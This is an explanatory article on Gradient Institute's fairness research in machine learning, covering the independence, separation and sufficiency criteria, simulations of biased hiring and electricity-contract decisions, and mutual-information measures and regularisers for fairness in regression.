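# Gradient Institute's research on fairness and bias in machine learning

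## The institute and the three fairness criteria it works with

Gradient Institute is an Australian nonprofit research organisation headquartered at the University of Sydney. It studies how artificial intelligence affects people, and advises governments and companies on using it. From 2018 to 2022, much of its research dealt with fairness in machine learning. Lenders, employers and insurers use models that learn from past records to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a cheap premium. These models can treat men and women, or people of different races, unequally even though nobody intended it. Fairness researchers try to define equal treatment in terms a computer can calculate, and then measure how far a model falls short.

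Three organisations founded the institute: IAG, Australia's largest general insurer and the lead partner; Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO; and the University of Sydney. The university announced the venture on 13 December 2018 in *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware artificial intelligence*. Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report* puts the formation in 2019, though the first blog posts are dated 6 December 2018. Bill Simpson-Young came from Data61 to be chief executive. The chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano, had co-founded Ambiata, a company that IAG wholly owned. All three founders provided funding, according to *Gradient Institute*, a profile by the MINT research lab. The institute now lists only IAG and the university as foundation members, and says IAG has given it substantial grants since the founding. IAG has therefore helped to pay for a research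 programme that includes insurance pricing, although the institute's paper on that subject argues for restraint by insurers.

The founders planned to do research, turn it into open-source tools that businesses and governments could adopt, and train people to use them. In the University of Sydney announcement, Simpson-Young said, "We want the future to be better than the past," and gave the example of recruitment, where a system that learns from old hiring records can disadvantage groups that were rare in an occupation.

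Gradient Institute's own index of articles gives these dates for the main outputs on fairness:

- 6 December 2018: two blog posts, "Helping machines to help us" and "Ignorance isn't bliss", the second with a simulation of hiring
- 25 March 2019: "Whose ethics?", a post on who chooses the values
- 3 December 2019: the white paper "Practical challenges for ethical AI"
- 18 and 25 February 2020: two papers on fairness in regression, where a model predicts a number
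- 4 August 2020: a paper on the ethics of insurance pricing
- 6 January 2021: the end of the first phase of Veritas, a project with the Monetary Authority of Singapore on fairness in credit scoring and marketing
- 13 January 2021: an article on a technical paper, written with the Australian Human Rights Commission and others, that simulates offers of electricity contracts
- 22 February 2022: an article in *IEEE Computer* on assessing fairness in practice
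- 16 March 2022: software that helps managers balance a system's objectives

The institute has since moved towards AI safety and governance. Its 2025 report covers guidance for Australian businesses, which the institute wrote with the government's National AI Centre, and a method for analysing the risks of several AI agents working together inside one organisation.

### Someone has to state the objective

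The early work rests on the premise that a machine learning algorithm uses the data a programmer supplies to find the predictions or actions that best meet the programmer's stated goal, and that nothing else counts. The first of the 2018 posts, which Data61 republished in Gradient Institute's *A powerful genie* (2019), compares the algorithm to a powerful genie that takes every wish literally. For example, a supermarket chain that asks only for the most profitable personalised offers may end up sending discounts on fresh produce to wealthy suburbs and discounts on soft drink and chips to poor ones, even if nobody at the company decided to do that.

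Gradient Institute's *Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* (2019) applies the same reasoning to a bank. If the bank's system has profit as its only objective, and refusing every member of a racial minority would raise profit, the system will refuse them. Copying the rules of an existing process is not a safeguard either. The white paper gives the example of a call centre whose rules forbid extensions on unpaid bills. If a pensioner who has just paid for a partner's funeral calls, a human operator may well bend the rule. An automated system that has only the written rule will not, because the decency of the old process came from the operators' discretion, which nobody had written down.

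This premise suits the models the institute was studying, each of which learns to predict one recorded outcome, such as repayment. It fits large language models less well, since they pick up norms and prejudices from text even though nobody listed these as objectives. It still holds for scoring applicants, and the institute drew from it the strong conclusion that ethical considerations count only if someone writes them down as quantities.

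Caetano and Simpson-Young (2019) gave an example in *Gradient Institute's submission to the public consultation*, on an Australian ethics framework for AI. A computer can't act on the instruction "be fair", but it can maximise total profit on condition that the profit margins on men and on women differ by no more than 10%. Writing that condition requires someone to choose the 10% limit and to compare margins rather than prices or the share of each sex that gets an offer. The white paper notes that researchers had already found dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, each of which favours different people.

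Stating the objective is the first of four challenges in the white paper. The second is to build a system that achieves it, and a well-chosen constraint will not fix a model that gets cause and effect wrong. The paper describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at low risk of death. The correlation in the records was real, because doctors knew these patients were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, so few of them died. An admission policy that relied on the model would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The other two challenges are human oversight, which publishing source code may do little to help, and regulation, which the paper recommends leaving largely to the existing regulators of each sector.

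### Whose ethics?

The institute was asked who should choose the definition of fairness often enough that its chief practitioner, Lachlan McCalman, wrote a post, *Whose ethics?*, about the question. Caetano and Simpson-Young answered it in their submission. They wrote that humans choose, because an AI system has no values or purposes of its own. They said government should state the country's ethical principles, and suggested wellbeing, fairness and autonomy. Within an organisation, senior decision-makers, designers, lawyers and experts in the field should identify what matters, and engineers should measure it and build a system with adjustable settings. The people responsible for deploying the system should then see each setting's drawbacks and whom it would affect, and decide whether and how to use the system.

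So the institute is meant to make the options visible without building its own ethics into the system. According to the white paper, designers should also consider the views of people the system may affect. It also holds that senior managers must remain accountable, even if they understand little of the mathematics, and not leave such decisions to technical staff, just as an aircraft's safety margin should not be set by the person who rivets on its skin.

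This is a sensible account of how organisations should make such decisions, but it leaves much of the power with the deployer. A bank that weighs its profit against fairness to applicants has a stake in the result, while the applicants are at most consulted. Caetano and Simpson-Young recognised this problem and looked to outside checks to address it: discrimination law that works for automated decisions, oversight by boards, and pressure from staff, customers and the public. How well their answer works depends on those checks, most of which they were asking the government to create.

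They also asked how to define the Australian ideal of a "fair go" precisely. It might mean equality of opportunity or equality of outcome, and many such definitions are incompatible with one another.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

The institute defines fairness precisely using criteria from the wider research literature. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan grouped many of the competing definitions of fairness under three headings in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, an online textbook that the white paper cites. All three criteria involve the same quantities. A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Y is the true outcome, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan. S is the score, the model's prediction for that person. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and | means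 "given".

Independence is the statement S ⊥ A: the score does not depend on group. For any score s and any two groups a and b,

P(S = s | A = a) = P(S = s | A = b).

For yes-or-no decisions, this criterion becomes selection parity, which requires selecting the same proportion of each group. It doesn't use Y, so an auditor can check it without knowing who was really suitable.

Separation, written S ⊥ A | Y, means that the score does not depend on group among people with the same true outcome. Its usual yes/no version, equal opportunity, applies this only to suitable people, so a suitable woman and a suitable man must have the same chance of selection. The full criterion also requires that unsuitable people be selected at the same rate in each group.

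Sufficiency reverses the condition to Y ⊥ A | S. Among people with the same score, the true outcome does not depend on group, so a score of 0.7 means the same chance of repayment in every group. The version for yes/no decisions is precision parity, which requires the same share of selected people to be suitable in every group.

The institute's early writings discuss a problem involving each criterion, though they do not use these names. *A powerful genie* warns that a CV filter with few women in its data will reject qualified women at a higher rate than qualified men, which is a failure of equal opportunity. (The post's claim that this will happen "consistently" is too strong, since scarce data causes more errors about women but does not determine whether they are rejected too often or too rarely.) The white paper describes an American algorithm that directed patients to special care according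 to their predicted medical costs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost, so the score did not satisfy sufficiency with health as the true outcome. The paper also asks whether child protection authorities should hold back from removing children in an Indigenous community with evidence of more serious abuse, so that its removal rate matches a similar community's, as selection parity would require. It leaves the question open, pointing to the Stolen Generations and to discrimination as matters no formula contains.

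### Why the criteria conflict

In a hypothetical pool of two groups of 100 applicants, 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second are suitable. The base rate, the share of suitable people, is therefore 60% in the first group and 30% in the second. A model that predicts suitability perfectly would select 90 people in total, as would a rule that takes the best 45 from each group.

| Rule | Group | Selected | Suitable among them | Selection rate | Opportunity | Precision |
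|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | First | 60 | 60 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect prediction | Second | 30 | 30 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Best 45 from each | First | 45 | 45 | 45% | 75% | 100% |
| Best 45 from each | Second | 45 | 30 | 45% | 100% | 67% |

With perfect prediction, every suitable person gets a place and no unsuitable person does, but the first group is selected at twice the rate of the second. Selecting 45 people from each group removes that gap but creates gaps in opportunity and precision. Fifteen suitable people in the first group lose their places, which lowers opportunity there to 75%, and fifteen unsuitable people in the second group gain places, which lowers precision there to 67%.

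A cleverer rule would not escape this, because the quantities are tied together by arithmetic. In any group,

selection rate × precision = base rate × opportunity,

since each side is the share of the whole group that is both suitable and selected. For the first group under the second rule, 45% × 100% equals 60% × 75%. If two groups have the same selection rate and the same precision, their left-hand sides are equal. With different base rates, their opportunity must then differ. One can equalise any two of the three measures but never all three, unless the rule selects no suitable people at all.

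Perfect prediction satisfies both separation and sufficiency, but real models make mistakes, and then these two criteria also conflict. Suppose a model selects 60 people from the first group, 48 of them suitable, and 30 from the second, 24 of them suitable. In both groups, it selects 80% of the suitable people, and its precision is also 80%. But the 12 mistaken selections in the first group come from only 40 unsuitable people, a rate of 30%, while the 6 in the second come from 70, a rate of about 9%. The model therefore satisfies equal opportunity but not full separation, because unsuitable applicants in the first group are more than three times as likely to be selected as those in the second.

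Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved the general result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), which the institute cites in its submission and its white paper. They required a given score to correspond to the same probability in every group, which is a form of sufficiency. They also required the average score of suitable people to be the same in every group, and the same for unsuitable people, which is separation in terms of averages. A model can meet all of these conditions only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. Better data can therefore ease the conflict between separation and sufficiency, but it doesn't help with selection parity, which even the perfect model in the table violates.

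Choosing among the criteria means deciding who should bear the errors, and that depends on the case. An unsuitable person who gets an interview loses an afternoon, whereas one who gets a loan may end up in debt. The choice also depends on how far one trusts the record of Y. The white paper describes a filter for childcare workers that learns from the choices of managers who preferred women to equally qualified men. The label recorded for each applicant is therefore the manager's decision, not the applicant's suitability. Suppose the second group in the table really had 60 suitable people, but prejudice meant that only 30 were recorded as suitable. A model that reproduced the record exactly would pass the tests for separation and sufficiency while repeating the prejudice. The test for selection parity, which ignores Y, would show the difference. According to the white paper, discrimination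 like that in the childcare case can be impossible to detect without further sources of data.

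## Simulations of how bias enters automated decisions

Real records rarely show how suitable the rejected applicants were, or how much prejudice affected the outcomes. In a simulation, researchers write the rules that produce the data, so they can introduce one kind of bias at a time and see how it affects a model. Gradient Institute first published a simulation of hiring in a blog post, followed in November 2020 by a set of simulations about electricity contracts.

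### Hiring without gender

In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan tested a remedy they had often seen in practice, deleting the protected attribute so that the model cannot use it. They simulated a pool of job applicants, about two-thirds of them men, and gave the model only each person's experience and gender. The company had hired roughly 20% of applicants after an interview, and the label recorded whether each person was hired. Being hired had a correlation of 0.49 with experience but only about 0.06 with gender, so hiring looked almost even-handed between men and women. Women in the pool, including many suitable ones, tended to have less experience than men.

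The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each piece of information by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(hired) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₀ + c₁ × experience + c₂ × male)),

where "male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Training picks the weights c₀, c₁ and c₂ that best fit the past decisions. Reid and O'Callaghan trained the model on four-fifths of the applicants and tested it on the rest. It predicted the company's decisions with 77% accuracy, and women made up 27% of the people it selected. When they retrained it without gender, accuracy fell to 74% and women's share fell to 17%. Given the make-up of the pool, the first model selected women about 72% as often as men, and the second about 40% as often. Equal opportunity also got worse.

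This happened because c₂ was negative. In the past decisions, a woman was more likely to get the job than a man with the same amount of experience, so the first model subtracted from men's scores. Without gender, the model could not distinguish suitable women from less suitable men with similar experience. Deleting gender did not hide it completely, since a simple classifier could predict it from experience alone with 66% weighted accuracy.

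The accuracy figures are useful mainly for comparing the two models. If accuracy is measured as the share of correct predictions, a rule that rejected everyone would be about 80% accurate. The first model was not necessarily fair, because it was still trained to predict the company's past decisions and still selected women less often than men.

### A simulated electricity retailer

The second project was for the Australian Human Rights Commission. In *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions*, Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2020) imagined an electricity retailer that uses a model to decide which applicants get a competitively priced contract. Gradient Institute led the technical work, and the other partners were Data61 and two consumer organisations, CHOICE and the Consumer Policy Research Centre. According to Gradient Institute's case study *Australian Human Rights Commission*,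 the institute also built an interactive simulation, which the Commission put on its website.

Australian retailers generally don't have to offer a competitive contract to everyone who asks. Customers who pay late, need a hardship plan or often phone the call centre cost more to serve, so the simulation labelled each customer as profitable or not. A logistic regression predicted this label, and anyone whose score passed a threshold got an offer. Lattimore and colleagues assumed that an offer always benefits the person, who is free to refuse it.

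The team usually trained the model on 10,000 invented customers. Runs with 20,000 and 50,000 gave the same results. A customer's profitability depended partly on data given to the model, such as income, and partly on random factors left out of that data, such as whether the customer tended to pay on time. The team preferred invented data because it protected privacy and because a real data set might contain every kind of bias at once.

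They measured selection parity, equal opportunity and precision parity, and separated three sources of inequality:

- society, as when lower pay makes one group less profitable in fact
- the data, which may be outdated, incomplete or wrong
- the model, whose design may add a gap of its own

These sources can reinforce one another, but they call for different remedies. Better data, for example, can't remove a gap that exists in the world. The paper lists five remedies: collecting more suitable data, editing the data to mask the protected attribute, using a more flexible model, adjusting the model's objective or thresholds, and changing the target. None of the scenarios simulates changing the target. Lattimore and colleagues illustrate it with credit history, which may be a reasonable measure of creditworthiness for older people but works badly for someone applying for a first loan.

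The paper's charts give gaps such as "25% less often", and neither the text nor the appendices specify whether this means 25 percentage points or a quarter less. The numbers fit the second reading. In the first scenario, the remedy changed only the decisions, so the ratio between the two groups' base rates should be the same before and after it. Since selection rate × precision = base rate × opportunity in any group, that ratio equals the selection ratio times the precision ratio, divided by the opportunity ratio. On the second reading, this gives 0.75 × 0.92 ÷ 0.96 = 0.72 before the remedy and 0.98 × 0.77 ÷ 1.05 = 0.72 after it.

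The table compares each group with everyone else, before and after the main remedy. A minus sign means the group had a lower rate.

| Scenario and group | Remedy | Selection | Opportunity | Precision | Accuracy for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Different base rates: Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | Lower threshold | −25% → −2% | −4% → +5% | −8% → −23% | 87% → 79% |
| 2. Outdated data: women | Current data | −16% → −1% | −13% → 0% | +5% → +1% | 88% → 93% |
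| 3. Biased labels: south-east Asian Australians | Unbiased labels | −10% → −1% | −1% → 0% | −1% → +1% | 93% → 94% |
| 4. Under-representation: people under 25 | 900 more records | +23% → not reported | −9% → not reported | +2% → not reported | 87% → 90% |
| 5. Attribute withheld: people under 25 | Age restored | −18% → +5% | −9% → +6% | +18% → +7% | 91% → 94% |

### The five scenarios

In the first scenario, nothing is wrong with the data or the model. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people have lower incomes on average, both in the simulation and in Australia, and income affects profitability, so the model reproduces an inequality in society. It can do this without data on race. If it also had no data on income, it might rely on postcode, which can act as a proxy for both.

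Lattimore and colleagues lowered the group's acceptance threshold until selection rates almost matched. The extra offers went to people with lower scores, more of whom were unprofitable, so the precision gap grew from 8% to 23%. Unequal base rates made some trade-off unavoidable. The retailer would probably have to cancel some of these customers' debts and bear the cost. The paper suggests that such measures could reduce the underlying inequality over time, but the simulation covers a single round of decisions and does not include the possibility that a cheaper contract makes bills easier to pay.

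The second scenario uses records from a time when women were less profitable on average, because they were more likely to take extended leave from work. That difference has since shrunk, but the model still gives a large negative weight to being female. The women it selects are profitable slightly more often than the men, a sign that it sets a higher bar for women. The retailer also loses some good customers as a result. Retraining on current data removes nearly all of the gaps, but a company that throws away its old records may not have enough data left. The alternative is to estimate how the pattern has changed and adjust for it.

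Biased labels are harder to detect. In the third scenario, call-centre staff are less willing to give extra time to customers with a south-east Asian name or accent. These customers then record more late payments and look less profitable, and the model learns this pattern through proxies such as postcode. It selects them 10% less often, yet the gaps in opportunity and precision are only 1% each, because both measures rely on the prejudiced labels, as with the childcare filter. Only selection parity shows the larger gap, but a real difference in base rates could produce the same result, as in the first scenario.

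In the simulation, the researchers' remedy was to train on unbiased labels, which a real retailer would not have. A retailer could try to change how its staff behave, or compare how they respond to different customers and lower the threshold to compensate. Lattimore and colleagues describe a similar check on police data, which compares a community's arrests for drug possession with the traces of drugs in its sewage. This can reveal the average bias against a group but not which individual records are wrong. The simulated customers did pay late, so calling their labels biased amounts to a judgement that the retailer should not hold against them a problem its own staff helped to cause.

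In the fourth scenario, people under 25 make up less than 1% of the training records. A missing credit history may indicate past trouble for an older person, whereas a young person may simply never have borrowed. The training data include too few young people for the model to learn this difference. It selects them 23% more often than older people but misses more of the suitable ones. The identity used above implies that young people in this data were about 38% more likely to be profitable, so they should have received even more offers. Adding 900 records raised accuracy for the group from 87% to 90%, but collecting more personal information reduces privacy. Giving the existing records more weight avoids that but magnifies the influence of any unusual person among them.

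The fifth scenario has plenty of records for both age groups, but the researchers removed age and everything that could stand in for it. Income predicted profitability well for older people but less well for the young, and the model had to treat both groups alike. The appendix shows that its predictions were nevertheless more accurate for under-25s (91%) than for older people (85%). But the model turned away too many profitable young people and made too many offers to unprofitable older ones. Comparing accuracy by group, a common first check, would have wrongly suggested that the model favoured the young.

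Restoring age raised overall accuracy from 88% to 90% and turned the selection and opportunity gaps slightly in favour of the young. These results come from separate models for the two groups, so a person's outcome can depend on which model assesses them.

Lattimore and colleagues attribute this last problem to the data in their overview and to the model in their analysis. The analysis also mentions under-representation, although both groups had ample records. Blaming either the data or the model is defensible, since deleting a column is a design decision that changes the data. The inconsistency suggests that the three sources are harder to separate in a real system than in a diagram, and an organisation running such a system would want to know whom to ask for a fix.

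### When deletion helps

In the second scenario, the researchers also tried deleting sex from the old records. The selection gap shrank from 16% to 10% and the opportunity gap from 13% to 8%. Browsing history, which had barely mattered before, took on a large negative weight because it is a proxy for sex. The proxy is imperfect, so the model also penalised some men who visit sites popular with women and spared some women who do not.

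Deleting the attribute helped with the outdated records but did harm in the hiring simulation and the fifth scenario, because the model used the attribute differently in each. With the outdated records, it used sex to lower women's scores, so deletion removed part of that penalty. In the hiring simulation, it used gender to compensate for a measure that underrated women. In the fifth scenario, it could not weight income correctly without age.

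Lattimore and colleagues nevertheless concluded that deletion is "rarely an effective approach" to reducing unfairness, but a few invented data sets can't show how often it works in practice. Reid and O'Callaghan had been more careful, describing the effect as variable, with a good chance of harm.

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, used real data to test the effect of deleting a protected attribute such as sex, race or citizenship. They used two large sets of American census records, to predict income and employment, and a set of Swiss employment records. For each, they trained logistic regressions and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, with and without the attribute. Deleting it cut the difference between the groups' selection rates by 15% to 80%, and the loss of accuracy was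 always below 1%.

In one of their tests, which closely resembles the hiring simulation, a model predicts whether people in New York earn at least $50,000, using only education and sex. With sex included, the model gave a positive prediction to 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. To get one, a man needed an associate's degree and a woman needed a master's. When sex was left out, the figures were 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, and accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

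The result is the opposite of Reid and O'Callaghan's, but the explanation is the same. In the hiring data, women were more likely to succeed than men with the same experience, so the attribute raised their scores and deleting it lowered them. In the New York data, women were less likely to have a high income than men with the same education, so deleting the attribute raised their scores.

Höltgen and Oliver also show how logistic regression can exaggerate a difference between groups. The group's weight shifts every member's total by the same amount, but the effect on the probability depends on the person's starting probability. Taking 0.75 off the total lowers a probability of 95% to 90%, but one of 68% to 50%. A penalty that hardly affects the safest applicants can therefore reverse the decision for many people near the threshold. In the census data on income, the model that used sex produced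 a gap in selection far larger than the gap in the true outcomes. Lattimore and colleagues used the same type of model, so this effect could also occur in their simulations.

Höltgen and Oliver used the Swiss data to approximate an Austrian system for deciding which jobseekers get costly training. Their gradient-boosted tree model classed 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men as too high-risk for training. When the model did not use gender, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%, and it ranked people by risk almost as well as before.

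This evidence suggests that "rarely" is too strong, at least where the aim is to bring selection rates closer together. It doesn't establish that organisations should delete protected attributes by default, and Höltgen and Oliver warn against that conclusion. They looked at selection rates and accuracy, not equal opportunity or precision, and did not compare deletion with other remedies such as adjusting thresholds. They recommend testing models with and without the attribute. Reid and O'Callaghan similarly advise checking whether a change helps the disadvantaged group.

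Companies have often deleted protected attributes, believing this avoids direct discrimination, which means treating someone differently because of, say, their sex. But Australian law also forbids indirect discrimination, where an unreasonable rule that applies to everyone disadvantages one group, so a model that relies on a proxy for the attribute can still expose a company to a claim. Lattimore and colleagues point out that using the attribute is not always unlawful, because the Sex Discrimination Act exempts special measures meant to achieve substantive equality.

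### What an invented data set can prove

One simulated case is enough to show that deleting gender from the data doesn't always help women, but not to show how common such cases are. The sizes of the gaps also depend on the settings the researchers chose. Lattimore and colleagues say they are not describing any real electricity company's conduct.

It is also hard to infer the cause of a gap from the gap alone. The researchers deliberately built one main problem into each scenario, so they know the cause. When an auditor finds that a real retailer selects one group less often, low incomes, old records and prejudiced staff may all be contributing. Baumann (2023), in *Bias on demand*, extended the approach with a general tool that generates synthetic data with different forms of bias, and used it to study how they interact.

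### Reception and later use

The press presented the technical paper mainly as a warning about legal risk. Information Age's *How can we make AI less biased* stressed possible breaches of the racial and sex discrimination acts, and FST (2020), a finance trade publication, applied the findings to mortgages, credit cards and insurance underwriting. Caetano and Simpson-Young wrote a version for general readers, *5 ways to help prevent AI from deepening social inequality*.

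The Australian Human Rights Commission's wider project on technology ended with a final report in 2021. The Commission later published guidance with the Actuaries Institute on discrimination in insurance pricing and underwriting, according to its submission *The need for human rights centred artificial intelligence* (2023). It also worked with National Australia Bank on a tool for assessing the human rights impact of AI in banking. In another submission, the Commission cited the technical paper as its fuller treatment of algorithmic bias and again called for an independent AI Safety Commissioner.

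Academic use of the paper extends beyond electricity to education. Arantes (2022), in *Personalization in Australian K-12 classrooms*, adopted its definition of algorithmic bias and asked what each of the three sources of inequality might mean for teachers whose data goes into classroom software. The study was conceptual, so it extended the framework without testing it.

The institute published the simulation code under an open licence, but few people seem to have built on it. The entry for *sim_algo_bias* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of public software, lists one star and no copies made for further development. Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of the technical paper. Höltgen and Oliver do not cite it, but their results are the most direct challenge to its advice on deletion.

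## Measuring and enforcing fairness when the prediction is a number

The simulated electricity retailer either made an offer or didn't, so the researchers could check its fairness by counting offers in each group. An insurer's model produces a premium, and a lender's may produce a loan amount. Among 10,000 customers, perhaps no two have a premium of exactly $1,043.27, so groups can't be compared by how often each premium occurs. Independence instead requires the probability density of premiums, the curve that shows how common each amount is, to be the same in every group. Separation requires the groups' premium densities to match among customers with the same true outcome. Sufficiency requires the groups' densities of true outcomes to match among customers with the same premium.

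Comparing only the groups' averages, a common shortcut, misses differences in spread. Suppose men and women who each cost an insurer $1,000 a year also pay $1,000 on average, but the men's premiums run from $900 to $1,100 and the women's from $500 to $1,500. The averages match, but many of the women pay far too much. In early 2020 the institute released two papers on fairness in regression. The first gives a way to compare the groups' probability densities without estimating them directly, and the second uses the comparison to train fairer models.

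### Guessing the group from the score

Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, began with the ratio of two densities. For independence, with groups labelled 0 and 1, it is

r = P(S | A = 1) / P(S | A = 0),

which equals 1 at every score if the criterion holds. Bayes' rule gives P(S | A) = P(A | S) × P(S) / P(A). Substituting this into the top and bottom cancels P(S), the density that is hard to estimate, and leaves

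r = [P(A = 1 | S) / P(A = 0 | S)] × [P(A = 0) / P(A = 1)].

Every term on the right-hand side is a probability of belonging to a group. The first factor can be estimated with an ordinary classifier, separate from the model under examination, that is trained to predict a person's group from the score. The second comes from counting the people in each group.

The other two criteria need two more classifiers, one that guesses the group from the true outcome Y and one that uses Y and S together. Let ρ(a | s), ρ(a | y) and ρ(a | y, s) be the probabilities that the three classifiers give to group a. The ratio for separation is then the average, over everyone in the data, of

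[ρ(1 | y, s) / ρ(0 | y, s)] × [ρ(0 | y) / ρ(1 | y)].

If the group is easier to guess from the outcome and score together than from the outcome alone, people with the same outcome get different scores depending on their group. The test for sufficiency instead makes the comparison with guessing from the score alone, so ρ(a | s) replaces ρ(a | y). An auditor needs only the predictions, outcomes and groups, so the method works on a secret pricing formula or even on decisions made by staff.

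Steinberg and colleagues preferred a second measure that uses the same classifiers. It is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells about another and is zero when it tells nothing. For n people, the estimates are

- independence: (1/n) Σ log [ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / p(aᵢ)]
- separation: (1/n) Σ log [ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, sᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)]
- sufficiency: (1/n) Σ log [ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, sᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ)]

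where aᵢ is the group person i really belongs to and p(aᵢ) is that group's share of the data. Dividing by the entropy, which is the uncertainty about the group before the extra information arrives, puts each result on a scale from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (as unfair as possible). For independence, the entropy is −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over the groups. For separation it is −(1/n) Σ log ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ), and for sufficiency the same with s in place of y.

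Suppose two groups are equal in size, and a classifier that uses only the score to guess a person's group gives each guess a probability of 0.8 and is right eight times in ten. Each right guess contributes log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 and each wrong one log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916. The average is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Dividing by the entropy of two equal groups, log 2 = 0.693, gives a normalised value of 0.28. On the same data, the density ratio is 4 for half the people and 1/4 for the other half, which averages 2.125.

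The ratio is hard to interpret because it has no obvious upper limit. It also compares only two groups at a time, so five groups would need ten ratios, whereas mutual information handles all the groups at once. And a single person whom the classifier assigns to a group with near certainty can dominate the average ratio.

### Four invented cases and a real one

To see how the measures behave, the team simulated 1,000 people, about 70% of them in one group, with true outcomes spread evenly between −10 and 10. They added random errors to the outcomes to make mock predictions, and altered one feature at a time. An accuracy of 0.50 in the table is no better than chance. The paper's table seems to have swapped the accuracies for S and Y, because the printed values contradict its text and its other results. The table below shows them in the corrected order.

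| Case | Accuracy of guess from S, Y, both | Ratio: independence, separation, sufficiency | Normalised mutual information: same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.03, 1.02, 1.02 | −0.003, −0.006, −0.006 |
| One group's scores shifted | 0.65, 0.50, 0.99 | 4.49, 9.71, 6.91 | 0.271, 0.890, 0.847 |
| One group's true outcomes shifted | 0.50, 0.69, 0.99 | 1.01, 6.36, 10.03 | −0.015, 0.841, 0.898 |
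| One group's scores more spread out | 0.59, 0.50, 0.76 | 1.17, 1.73, 1.49 | 0.082, 0.324, 0.258 |

True mutual information is never negative, so the small negative values are estimation errors. In the third case, the scores are similar across groups even though the outcomes differ, so the model satisfies independence but badly violates the other two criteria. In the last case, the separation measure reaches 0.324 even though both groups have the same average error, so comparing average errors would miss the disparity.

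Steinberg and colleagues then used the Communities and Crime data, which combine census figures with reported violent crime for 1,994 American communities. Their protected group was communities where more than half the residents identified as Black. They trained a linear model with a fairness regulariser that Richard Berk and colleagues had proposed in 2017. This term in the training objective penalises differences between the groups' average predictions among communities with similar true outcomes, which encourages a limited form of separation.

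When the penalty had little weight, the model came close to sufficiency but violated independence and separation. It predicted more crime for Black communities than for others with the same recorded crime rate. A heavier penalty pulled all the predictions towards the average and made them less accurate. Separation and independence improved, but the model no longer came close to sufficiency, and communities with the same prediction had different recorded crime rates depending on race. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved this conflict between separation and sufficiency for risk scores. The test treats reported crime as actual crime, so it can't detect bias in which crimes get reported.

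The separation ratio reached its ideal value at a lighter penalty than mutual information did. The team found that the average ratio can be near 1 even when a model is clearly unfair to both groups in equal amounts. This was a further reason to prefer mutual information.

### Putting the measure into the training objective

A month later Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, turned mutual information into a fairness regulariser. Training looks for the model parameters that minimise

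fitting loss + λ × parameter penalty + γ × fairness penalty.

The experiments use average squared error as the fitting loss and a parameter penalty that discourages large weights. Users choose the fairness weight γ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

The fairness penalty is simpler than the full measure. The mutual information between score and group equals the entropy of the group minus the uncertainty about the group that remains once the score is known. Training can't change the first term, so it only needs to maximize the remaining uncertainty. The penalty for independence is therefore (1/n) Σ log ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ), which rises as the classifier gets better at identifying people's groups. The penalty for separation uses ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, sᵢ) instead, and the penalty for sufficiency is the separation penalty minus the independence penalty.

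Each adjustment to the model changes the scores, so the classifier needs retraining every time. Logistic regression finds its weights through a repeated search, which would mean running a full search inside every step of another. The team instead used least-squares probabilistic classification, a method from Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues that finds the weights in one calculation:

Ψ = (ΦᵀΦ + κI)⁻¹ΦᵀG.

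Each row of Φ holds one person's score and, for separation, the true outcome. G marks each person's group with a 1, I is the identity matrix, and κ limits the size of the weights Ψ. The results can be negative, so a smooth function makes them positive before the method rescales them to add up to 1. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Compute everyone's score with the current model.
2. Solve the equation for the classifier's weights.
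3. Work out the probability that the classifier gives to each person's real group.
4. Turn these probabilities into the fairness penalty and add it to the other two terms.
5. Calculate how the total responds to each model parameter, including its effect through the classifier, and adjust the parameters.

### What fairness cost in accuracy

Steinberg and colleagues compared this method with two regularisers from Berk's team. The "group" version lets errors in opposite directions cancel within a group, and the "individual" version does not. All three methods started from the same linear model. For a range of fairness weights, they plotted the share of variation the model explained (R²) against the remaining unfairness. They measured unfairness on data not used in training, with two estimators separate from the training penalty.

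On the crime data, a quadratic classifier, which also uses squares and products of its inputs, lost the least accuracy for a given improvement in independence or separation. Berk's group regulariser did about as well at some settings, but it never fully satisfied either criterion, and separation got worse again at high weights. The individual regulariser did poorly, although neither of Berk's regularisers was designed to meet these exact criteria.

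A linear version of the institute's classifier failed on the crime data. It was too simple to detect the remaining dependence, so the penalty could not remove it. The task on the second dataset was to predict law students' grades, with race as the protected attribute, using a random sample of 5,000 from more than 20,000 students. The linear version mostly worked on this task, and the other methods performed much as before.

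The main advantage of the institute's method was speed. With ten times the data, it takes about ten times as long to run, while Berk's regularisers take about a hundred times as long because their running time grows with the square of the number of records. The team wrote the code for all the methods and timed them on the same base model. In the supplement, the least-squares shortcut did as well as a full logistic regression nested inside training and ran much faster.

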